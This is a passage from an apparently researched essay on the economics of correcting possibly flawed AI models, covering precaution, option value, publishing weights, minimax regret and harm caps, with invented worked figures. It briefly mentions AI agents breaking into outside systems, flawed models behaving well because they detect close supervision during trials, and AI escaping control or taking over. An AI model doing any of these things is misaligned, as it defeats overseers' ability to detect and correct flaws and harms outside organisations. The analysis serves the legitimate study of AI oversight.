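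Fixing problems later is reasonable when faults develop gradually and users can recognise them. It fails if the harm is irreversible, or if nobody can recall the model because its weights are public. Castro and McLaughlin's contrast between speculative concerns and concrete benefits is also less persuasive than in 2019, because AI companies have now reported agents breaking into outside organisations' systems.

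Druzin and colleagues quote another critic of regulation, McGinnis, who contrasts the certain benefits of AI with risks that experts disagree about. But it can be worth accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one, as the overseers in the worked example do when they pay for retraining.

Since 2013 a European industry group has promoted an innovation principle, asking EU institutions to assess fully how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Some critics see this as lobbying to neutralise precaution, but Kaivanto defends a weak reading, in which the wording need only mean counting all the losses from a mistaken ban. For an AI correction, those include what users lose during a delay. The weak precautionary and innovation principles are then compatible, because each guards against ignoring one of two errors, a mistaken approval or a mistaken ban.

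### Where cost-benefit analysis breaks down

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life give states a legal duty to act against the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. They deny that this duty depends on a cost-benefit test. They interpret "cost-effective" measures in the Rio Declaration as the cheapest means to a given end, whereas a cost-benefit test would also require the end to be worth its cost. Kaivanto rejects that interpretation, so scholars disagree about what even the weak form of the principle requires.

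Overseers can compare the cost-effectiveness of two measures without estimating H, the harm a flaw would do. In the worked example, retraining the model lowers the chance of a flaw by 2 percentage points for $200 million, or $100 million per point. The restriction reduces expected harm by as much as a 1.5-point drop would, for about $33 million per point, so it is better value. Overseers still need a target, though, and whoever sets it has to judge how much harm is at stake. If the law required overseers to bring the risk down to the equivalent of a 3 percent chance of a flaw, restriction alone would fall short and retraining would be just enough.

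Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle but says cost-benefit analysis can mislead in two ways. First, extreme events may be much more common than ordinary experience suggests. Scientists estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide has about a 5 percent chance of warming the planet by more than five degrees. Depending on the shape of the distribution, the chance of warming above ten degrees could be almost zero or more than 1 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman has argued that, under some standard assumptions, such extremes make the expected loss infinite.

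AI flaws could pose a less dramatic version of this problem. The $20 billion in the worked example could be the average of a 99 percent chance of $1 billion in harm and a 1 percent chance of $1.9 trillion. After 50 such flaws, overseers would have a 60 percent chance of never having seen the larger disaster. Overseers who had not seen it would estimate the harm at $1 billion and put the break-even probability at 41 percent instead of 3 percent. A precautionary attitude would correct this error, because overseers with no disasters on record greatly underestimate the average harm.

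The opposite danger is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation, as it can under the break-even rule when H is vast. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and a regulator who assigned a large enough loss to extinction would have banned them all. Phillips-Robins recommends starting with the numbers but also requiring a plausible explanation in words whenever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. For an AI correction, overseers would have to explain how training could have produced the flaw, why audits would miss it, and how the correction would reduce the danger. That explanation would usually be easier to give for a restriction, which can limit the harm without fixing the flaw, than for another round of the same training.

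## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

Under the break-even rule, overseers either correct a system now or never correct it. In practice, they can often wait and decide after learning more. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open, and it matters most when one of the options cannot be reversed.

### Publishing a model's weights

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. Anyone could then download and run the model, and nobody could recall the copies. Publishing would yield $500 million, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would do $20 billion of harm. Publishing now would lose $500 million on average and never publishing would yield nothing, so the developer should keep the weights private if those are the only choices.

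The developer could also wait six months, at a cost of $40 million. If research in that time were certain to show whether the model had a flaw, the developer would publish in 95 cases out of 100 and earn $500 million each time. That averages $475 million, or $435 million after paying for the wait.

The research might reveal nothing, in which case the developer would still have no good reason to publish. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth, multiplied by $475 million, exceeds $40 million, which means a chance above about 8 percent. Waiting without learning anything is otherwise a loss, but the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives one exception. Delay can also help if the action itself will do more good later, as publication might once people had better defences against misuse.

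Research will more often give a partial answer, such as a clean audit. Publishing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a flaw is below 2.5 percent. If an audit detects fewer than 51 percent of flaws, a clean result cannot lower a 5 percent chance that far. The developer would then keep the weights private whatever the auditors reported, so it should not pay for the audit. A wait that costs $40 million is justified only if the audit detects more than about 55 percent of flaws. At 70 percent, the wait is worth about $143 million.

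Waiting can be better even when publishing now looks worthwhile. If the chance of a flaw were 1 percent, publishing now would gain $300 million on average, but waiting to find out for certain whether there is a flaw would gain $455 million.

### Wild land and sunk investments

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this reasoning in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that a planner could develop but never restore. The planner may later learn how much the land is worth undeveloped, but that knowledge is useless if the land has already been developed. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning will therefore develop too readily, even if the planner is neutral about risk. The OECD, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, calls the value of the information gained by such a delay "quasi-option value". It adds that this value requires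 an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck (1990) had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms cannot recover most of what they invest but can usually postpone investing. As *Beyond Puts and Calls* explains, a firm that commits today gives up the option of waiting, and should count that loss as one of the costs of committing. It should therefore not commit to a project that would barely make a profit.

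*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) treats the two theories as separate measures of how uncertainty and irreversibility change the value of waiting. In the weights example, the quasi-option value is $475 million, which is what the information is worth to a developer that has already decided to wait. The right to postpone the decision, which is closer to Dixit and Pindyck's measure, is worth $435 million because the cost of waiting is subtracted.

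### Two irreversibilities

So far, irreversibility has been a reason for caution, because nobody can undo the harm. But overseers can't undo many of the losses from a precaution either. A developer that delays may never regain its lead, which is why Anthropic's six-week delay was a sacrifice, and customers who rebuild their products around a rival's model may not come back. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that a regulator that acts too early also gives up an option, because governments rarely repeal rules.

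Retraining has the same problem, since the developer cannot recover the $200 million it spends on an unneeded correction. In the worked example, retraining now leaves an expected loss of $800 million, including the cost of retraining and the harm from any remaining flaw. If the overseers could instead keep the model in use for a few months, learn for certain whether it had a flaw, and retrain only if it did, their expected loss would be $515 million plus the extra harm a flaw did in the meantime. Waiting is better if less than about 58 percent of the harm would occur during the wait.

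That calculation assumes they are certain to learn the truth. If a tenth of the harm would occur during the wait, and they would retrain anyway if they learned nothing, waiting is better only when the chance of learning the truth is above about 15 percent.

Climate economists face the same trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions too early and the damage from cutting them too late. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point, it is worth paying extra to act early. Overseers of an AI system can likewise compare how quickly they would learn about a possible flaw with how quickly it could do harm. Bad medical advice does its harm gradually, so they may learn enough before most of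 it happens, but an agent that breaks into other computers could do most of its damage in a weekend.

### When the prospect of learning calls for more caution

Expecting to know more later does not always justify overseers being more careful now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, using a model of a good whose use may cause future damage, where scientific progress gradually reveals how severe the damage will be. In their model, the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion.

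Both terms describe u, the function that gives people's wellbeing at each level of consumption. Risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much people dislike uncertainty. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much more they set aside when their future becomes more uncertain. In a common form of u, a single number ρ represents the dislike of risk, and at consumption c risk aversion is ρ/c and prudence is (ρ + 1)/c. The condition is then ρ + 1 > 2ρ, or ρ < 1. At ρ = 1, halving a society's consumption hurts it exactly as much as doubling it would help. Economists usually assume that ρ is 1 or more, in which case the prospect of learning would not by itself justify more prevention today.

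The condition is this strict because information has two opposing effects. People who will know more later can respond better to what they find, so they will be better off on average and have less need to protect themselves now. But what they consume later will also depend more on what they discover, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less today. The second effect outweighs the first only when prudence is high enough.

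This result concerns learning alone, and irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's conclusion is reliable for all-or-nothing choices, such as publishing the weights, but less so for matters of degree, such as how many people may use a model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the conclusion holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very reluctant to trade consumption today for consumption later. In the common version of u, that reluctance corresponds to a high ρ, so the two results point the same way.

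### Learning with time or learning from use

Economists have applied these ideas to AI and come to opposite recommendations, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if this disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

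Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average and leaves half of the sectors that have adopted the technology unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one would have fallen to 8 percent, but by their formula only about 3 percent of sectors should have adopted the new technology.

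If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. When the damage from misuse would exceed what the technology produces, faster progress calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage would be smaller, faster progress favours more adoption.

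In the model, people learn over time whether a disaster is coming, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's work and called it "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, a wider release in the first period makes it more likely that any harm shows up before the second. If the weights example is spread over two equal years, a full release earns $250 million a year and a flawed model does $10 billion of harm a year. A full release in the first year is certain to expose a flaw by the end of that year, and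 a release half that size has a 50 percent chance of doing so. The table shows the best first-year release, calculated from Gans's payoff formulas because the thresholds printed in his draft do not follow from them.

| Chance of a flaw | No learning | Learning from use, release reversible | Learning from use, release irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Full release | Full release | 63% of full release |
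| 2.8% | None | Full release | 45% of full release |
| 4% | None | Full release | None |
| 6% | None | None | None |

If the developer can withdraw the model, learning from use raises the highest acceptable chance of a flaw from 2.5 to 4.9 percent. The developer accepts an expected loss in the first year to find out whether the second year will be safe. If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic developer hold back and a pessimistic one release a little.

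The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much testers can learn without a release. At a 4 percent chance of a flaw, a reversible full release is worth $90 million over the two years. Testing for a year and releasing only after a clean result is worth more if the tests catch more than about 62 percent of flaws. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a short trial of a social media algorithm could miss its wider effects.

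Gans's argument has some support when flaws are rare, because a widely used model would soon produce harms that a few hundred test prompts would probably miss. Somebody still has to notice those harms, which is much easier with an obviously dangerous answer than with a subtle error in code.

Learning from use doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that a takeover by AI systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task would be irreversible. Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where people can observe some harm and respond, so his argument for early release should not persuade overseers who fear that a model will escape their control.

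### Limited trials

A trial can provide some of the information that a release would, without exposing everyone to the risk. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman list experimental adoption in a few sectors among the questions their model leaves open.

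*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better technology. Installing the system earns money at once but ties the company to today's technology. A pilot earns nothing, but it teaches the company how to use AI well and leaves it free not to install the system. Running a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns raises the expected value of its later decision by more than the pilot costs.

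In one illustration, a pilot is worth 0.117 in arbitrary units, waiting is worth 0.014, and immediate installation is worth −0.098. These values assume that the installed system would capture only a fifth of later improvements in AI. If it captured four-fifths, immediate installation would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. Greater uncertainty about future technology makes pilots and waiting more valuable, but not immediate installation, because only a company that has not yet committed can avoid the bad outcomes.

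Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, counts only the profit of the company running a pilot and assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn. Overseers also have to count the harm a trial might do to other people.

In the original weights example, suppose six months of laboratory research has only a 20 percent chance of revealing whether the model has a flaw. Waiting would be worth $55 million. The developer could instead run the model on its own servers for a few thousand selected users, at a cost of $60 million and with a 60 percent chance of finding out. The trial is worth $225 million before counting any harm. Each 1 percent of a flaw's total harm that could occur during the trial reduces that value by $10 million on average, so the trial is better than waiting if it exposes people to less than 17 percent of the harm.

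Capping use and requiring human approval for risky actions could keep the share well below that for most flaws. But if a single run could do all the harm, the trial would lose $775 million on average.

Tewari warns that a company may get an impressive demonstration from a pilot but learn nothing that lasts. A safety trial has the same weakness if its users are more careful than the public, or if a flawed model behaves well because it detects close supervision. He also advises companies to state in advance which results would make them proceed or stop. Otherwise, a developer that has already paid for a trial can explain away bad results or extend the trial indefinitely.

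### Which corrections can overseers reverse?

Reversibility is a matter of degree. Overseers can lift a restriction in an afternoon, but users cannot recover the benefits they missed while it was in place. The table shows what remains possible after each correction.

| Correction | What overseers can do later | What they cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model's uses | Lift or tighten the restriction | Benefits lost in the meantime |
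| Pause training or release | Resume, perhaps with better methods | Time, and possibly a lead |
| Retrain or roll back, keeping the old weights | Return to the old version or study it | Money spent on the correction |
| Withdraw the model, keeping the weights | Put it back on sale | Customers who have settled elsewhere |
| Delete the weights | Train another model | The original model and any evidence in it |

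Restrictions and short pauses therefore suit overseers who expect to learn something soon. Kaivanto's waiting zone depends on the same expectation. Without research or monitoring to inform the next decision, a pause only postpones it. A long pause can also become hard to reverse if staff leave or rivals take the market.

Overseers can switch away from a flawed system more easily if a safer alternative is available. Gans points to nuclear power, where designs chosen for military reasons crowded out others that might have been safer or more efficient. He suggests that governments fund neglected approaches to AI so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful.

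Deletion removes more options than any other correction. A developer that keeps the weights can restore the model if the suspicion proves unfounded, and investigators who later discover a new kind of flaw in a related model can look for it in the old weights. Storing the weights is cheap compared with training. The main argument for deletion is that thieves may steal stored weights.

Old weights also become cheaper to replace. At the rate Amodei guessed, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for about $25 million. If thieves had a 1 percent chance of taking the old weights and would do $5 billion of harm with them, deleting the weights would prevent $50 million of expected harm. After subtracting the replacement cost, deletion would be worthwhile unless the old model was worth more than $25 million as evidence or as a model whose record people already knew.

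## Which corrections are worth making when the chance of a flaw is unknown?

Overseers who put the chance of a flaw at 5 percent can compare it with the 3 percent at which retraining breaks even, but many will have no figure they can defend. Developers describe the chance in words such as "very unlikely", and a clean audit lowers it by an unknown amount if nobody has measured how often such audits catch flaws. Several decision rules don't rely on a single estimate, but they lead to very different amounts of correction.

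### Minimising regret

The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, overseers find the largest regret each action could cause and choose the action for which it is smallest.

In the worked example, leaving a flawed model alone is $9.7 billion worse on average than retraining it, while retraining a sound model wastes $300 million. The overseers should retrain, because that limits their largest regret to $300 million instead of $9.7 billion. This comparison doesn't use p, the chance of a flaw, so they should retrain however small p is.

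*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most that decision-makers could owe if they had to compensate people for every wrong choice.

Maximin also favors retraining. In the worst case the model is flawed, and leaving it alone loses $20 billion while retraining loses $10.3 billion on average. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. They agree here because retraining costs so little compared with the harm. Overseers using minimax regret act as if the chance of a flaw were 50 percent and retrain whenever the break-even probability is below that, while those using maximin act as if the flaw were certain and retrain whenever it is below 100 percent. If retraining cost $6 billion, its break-even probability would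 be 61 percent, and only overseers using maximin would retrain.

Both results depend on treating the outcome of retraining as an average. Maximin ranked retraining last in the earlier comparison because the flaw might survive after the overseers had spent $200 million. Minimax regret also gives a different answer if the outcome of retraining is unknown. Retraining might put a flaw into a sound model, leaving the overseers $20.2 billion worse off than if they had done nothing, while leaving a flawed model alone is at most $19.8 billion worse than retraining it successfully. Overseers can therefore decide without estimating p only if they trust their estimates of the removal rate and the chance of a new flaw.

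Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that decision theory does not rank maximin, minimax regret and expected value maximisation. They add that the chosen action can vary markedly with the possibilities that decision-makers consider. They object to ruling out possibilities without good reason, and also to considering so many that credible information is ignored. If earlier models have a good record, overseers ignore credible information when they treat every chance of a flaw from 0 to 100 percent as possible.

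A range is often easier to defend than a single figure. If the overseers can say only that p is between 0 and 5 percent, leaving the model alone costs them on average at most $200 million more than retraining would, and retraining wastes at most $300 million. Minimax regret then favours leaving it alone. Overseers using this rule retrain if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability, and overseers using maximin retrain if the top of the range is. Raising the top of the range from 5 to 7 percent reverses the minimax-regret decision, so the dispute is then about the upper limit of p instead of its exact value.

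### Asking how large the chance would have to be

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends "breakeven analysis" to regulators who cannot put a figure on a benefit. They ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. In 2014, for example, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in all new vehicles sold after 2018. Its main estimates were $546 million to $620 million for the cost and $265 million to $396 million for the benefits it could quantify. The other benefits, such as easier parking and sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own children, therefore had to be worth roughly $150 million to $355 million.

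Overseers can ask the same question about p, and they don't need to agree on a figure if their estimates are all above 3 percent or all below it. If some are above and some below, Sunstein would have officials identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the measure would be justified. For the model in the worked example, they might announce that retraining is worthwhile if at least 3 in 100 models with the same test record have a $20 billion flaw. The missing information would include how often the tests catch planted flaws.

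Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that people who cannot estimate a risk can reliably set limits on it. He lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including a nuclear meltdown caused by a tsunami, and argues that years of approving similar projects without harm make officials more dismissive of risk. The method may also seem so simple that they trust the result too much.

Farber warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the overseers think there is a 90 percent chance that flaws occur in 1 percent of models like theirs, and a 10 percent chance that they occur in 30 percent. The rate is probably below the break-even point, but the average chance of a flaw is 3.9 percent, so retraining gains $90 million on average.

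### Capping the expected harm

Overseers can also set a limit on the expected harm they will tolerate and reduce people's exposure to the system until it is below that limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this idea to criminals who use AI models for cyberattacks. Their formula is:

tolerated exposure = cap / expected harm under ordinary public access

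The reference cap is $1 billion a year, a figure taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. To keep the added harm within the cap, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

These figures are illustrative and depend on the researchers' assumptions, and they leave out any help that AI gives defenders. The calculation uses estimates of total cybercrime damage, which range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even at the bottom of that range, the model would add $13.6 billion in damage, so the finding that public access exceeds the cap does not depend on a precise estimate. Anterola and colleagues want companies to use the method to set and audit thresholds, but say it should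 not be the only basis for release decisions.

The expected harm from a possible flaw still depends on p, the chance that the flaw exists. Overseers without an estimate of p can use the highest value they cannot rule out. If the cap in the worked example were $500 million and they could not rule out 10 percent, the expected harm would be $2 billion and they could tolerate 25 percent of normal exposure. If they could not rule out any value, they would use 100 percent and could tolerate only 2.5 percent of normal exposure.

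A cap on expected harm applies regardless of what it costs to meet. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the expected harm is $1 billion if the overseers leave the model alone, $700 million if they apply the $50 million restriction, $600 million if they retrain, and $420 million if they do both. To meet a $500 million cap, they would have to make both corrections, which in this case is worth the money. To meet a $400 million cap, they would have to remove another $20 million of expected harm, whatever the price.

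### Correcting the same system again

Retraining the model in the worked example lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 to 3 percent, which is the break-even point. The overseers still have no proof that the model is sound, so they could retrain it again. The table shows what happens if each round costs the same, removes half of the remaining flaws and has the same chance of introducing a new one.

| Times retrained | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Expected loss, including retraining |
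|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $1 billion |
| 1 | 3% | $800 million |
| 2 | 2% | $800 million |
| 3 | 1.5% | $900 million |
| 4 | 1.25% | $1.05 billion |
| 6 | 1.06% | $1.41 billion |

The second round of retraining gains nothing on average, so overseers who follow the break-even rule would stop after the first. Overseers who continue for four rounds end up worse off than if they had never started. Retraining would never bring the chance of a flaw below 1 percent, because new flaws would appear as fast as it removed old ones.

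Overseers who follow minimax regret or maximin would keep retraining, because a flaw is still possible after each round and nothing they have already done changes the figures they compare. Under minimax regret, the largest regret is $9.7 billion if they stop and $300 million if they retrain. Under maximin, the worst-case loss is $20 billion if they stop and $10.3 billion if they retrain.

The cycle ends if they choose the number of rounds in advance and compare whole plans. On the same figures, the best plan is then four rounds under minimax regret and six under maximin. Both are still more than the one round justified under the break-even rule at a 5 percent chance of a flaw.

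Repeating the retraining is even worse than the table suggests, because the flaws that survive one round are mostly the hard ones from the earlier example. If the second round removed only 32 percent of the old flaws that survived the first, it would prevent about $210 million of expected harm but cost $300 million, including the harm from new flaws. A different kind of correction is more promising, since applying the $50 million restriction after one round of retraining still gains $130 million.

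A fixed budget can also stop the cycle. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator that divides an AI company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. The budget limits how much service customers lose and allows no advance to be delayed by more than 12 months. Among the fixed divisions that meet both limits, the regulator uses minimax regret, choosing the one with the smallest worst-case regret across 13 assumptions about safety research.

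In the ten cases where safety research does not also speed up capabilities, the chosen division raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with an informed choice from the same options. This regret reaches 5 to 6 points at the main budget when safety research does speed up capabilities. The risk can remain large even when the regret is small. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the best fixed division at that budget lowers it only to between 55 and 58 percent.

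### Five corrections compared

The break-even probabilities of different corrections show which ones overseers can justify with the least knowledge of p. The comparison below uses invented figures, keeps the $20 billion harm from the worked example, and assumes that no customers leave for a riskier rival.

The restriction lasts three months and blocks uses that would account for 5 percent of a flaw's harm. The limited release gives the model to a few users for six weeks. It prevents 35 percent of the harm, after allowing for harm during the trial and the cost of fixing what it reveals. The training delay also lasts six weeks, which the developer uses to reduce the chance of a flaw in its next model by a tenth. Withdrawal gives up the current model's full value of $2 billion. Scrapping the model means using a changed method to train a new one, which has a 2 percent chance of a flaw. This costs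 $215 million for computing and staff, plus $185 million for the six-month delay.

| Correction | Rough cost | Can overseers reverse it? | Does it work without a diagnosis? | Does it yield information? | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short restriction on use | $10 million | Yes, almost at once | Yes, if it covers the most dangerous uses | Little, unless testing continues | 1% |
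| Release to a few users first | $60 million | Yes, by widening or ending the trial | Yes, if the flaw shows up and someone notices | Yes, about the model in use | 0.9% |
| Delayed training | $45 million | Training can resume, but the time is lost | Only if the developer improves its methods | About methods, but not about the finished model | 2.3% |
| Withdrawal from service | $2 billion | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights, though customers may not return | Yes, if the developer controls every copy | None from use, though auditors can still study the model | 10% |
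| Scrapping and retraining | $400 million | Only if the developer keeps the old weights | Only if the new method makes flaws less likely | Some, if auditors compare the two models | 4% |

The first two corrections are worthwhile even if only 1% of models have a flaw. Someone proposing to scrap the model has to defend an estimate of at least 4%, and someone proposing to withdraw it permanently has to defend one of at least 10%. Overseers using minimax regret or maximin would scrap an existing model regardless of the chance that it has a flaw, because a new one costs them no more than $800 million on average, including the harm from any flaw in it.

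The ranking depends on how much of the harm each correction prevents. If flawed models usually behaved well under close supervision during a trial, a limited release might prevent only 10 percent of the harm. It would then break even at a 3 percent chance of a flaw, no better than retraining the existing model. A restriction that targeted the wrong uses might prevent 1 percent of the harm and break even at a 5 percent chance.

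A training delay may also achieve less than the table assumes. In Gan's model, slowing capability research helps by giving safety research more time. At the main budget, letting the regulator slow capability research reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point more than the best plan that took computing power only from customers. With a budget six times as large, the extra reduction was 9 to 16 points. These results come from assumed risks, but they suggest that a short delay adds little if a developer can immediately put more computing power into safety.

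### Making a blanket correction cheap

A blanket correction covers every model of some kind, whether or not anyone suspects a flaw in a particular one. Most of the harm it does is to sound models, so overseers should design it to do little damage when it is unneeded.

Reversibility helps because overseers can stop paying once they learn that a system is probably sound.

A fallback version can change whether withdrawal is worthwhile. Withdrawing the model in the worked example costs $2 billion because users get nothing in return. If the developer could switch them to a sound earlier model worth three-quarters as much, withdrawal would cost $500 million and break even at a 2.5 percent chance of a flaw in the current model. If the earlier model had a 1 percent chance of an equally harmful flaw, the break-even point would be 3.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance of a flaw in the current model, withdrawal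 would then gain $300 million, whereas it would lose $1 billion without a fallback. Developers can prepare by keeping an older model in working order and testing that customers' products still run on it.

Trying a correction on a random sample of users shows what it costs before it is applied to everyone. The worked example assumes that retraining causes $30 million worth of refused requests. If the true figure were $130 million, retraining would break even at a 4 percent chance of a flaw instead of 3 percent. A developer could discover this by giving the retrained model to a random tenth of users and comparing their experience with everyone else's. The developer would learn much less about the benefit, since a rare flaw might not appear in either group.

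Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a more general argument for treating only part of a population. Suppose a school district's pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average, and the district knows only that the average under a new programme would be between 0 and 4 years. Minimax regret favours giving the programme to a share of pupils equal to the largest possible gain, 1.3 years, divided by the 4-year range, which is 32.5 percent. In Manski's example, good results raise that share to 40, 50 and 70 percent over the next three years, and then to 100 percent.

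The same formula applied to retraining gives 9.7/(9.7 + 0.3), or 97 percent. But a developer cannot pay for only 97 percent of a training run, and *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski 2008) makes an exception to the method for large fixed costs. The method suits restrictions and filters better, because a developer can apply them to some accounts and not others.

Manski answers the objection that similar customers should get the same protection by pointing out that societies already accept random tax audits and medical trials. He concedes that partial treatment fails if the harm spreads beyond the people who go untreated, as it does with carbon emissions. An AI agent that broke into other companies' computers would also harm people beyond the unprotected customers, so protecting a random sample of customers is a poor way to introduce safeguards against it.

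An end date limits the cost of a correction that nobody gets round to lifting. At $10 million every three months, a forgotten restriction on a sound model would cost $200 million over five years, as much as retraining it. Anyone who wants to extend the restriction should have to show that another three months would be worth the cost. Overseers should plan tests to run during the restriction that could supply this evidence.

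### Cheap measures may also be weak

A low break-even probability shows that a measure is worth having, but not whether it is enough. The short restriction breaks even at a 1 percent chance of a flaw, but at 5 percent it gains only $40 million on average, compared with $55 million for the training delay, $200 million for scrapping the model and $290 million for the limited release. Above about 5.7 percent, scrapping the model is better than the limited release.

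A short restriction might not prevent the harm it seems to prevent. If the flaw is still there when the restriction ends and then does all the damage it would have done earlier, the overseers have paid $10 million only to delay that damage.

Cheap measures do the most harm when overseers adopt them in place of stronger ones. At a 10 percent chance of a flaw, choosing the limited release over scrapping the model would reduce the expected benefit by $560 million. A cap on expected harm is useful here because overseers can check whether the risk remaining after a correction exceeds it. With a $500 million cap and a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the limited release and the short restriction would both exceed the cap, leaving $650 million and $950 million of expected harm. Scrapping the model would leave $400 million, which is within the cap.

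Heavy measures could reduce harm far more than light ones, according to Anterola and colleagues' estimates for cyberattacks. They estimate that safety filters would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion a year, which is still 39 times their reference cap. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion, and keeping the model inside the company to less than $0.01 billion. These figures concern deliberate misuse, and a hidden flaw could also do harm when a vetted customer uses the model. The researchers also chose the strength of each measure themselves. Before anyone relies on vetted access to keep harm below the cap, they want auditors to measure how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users get around the filters.
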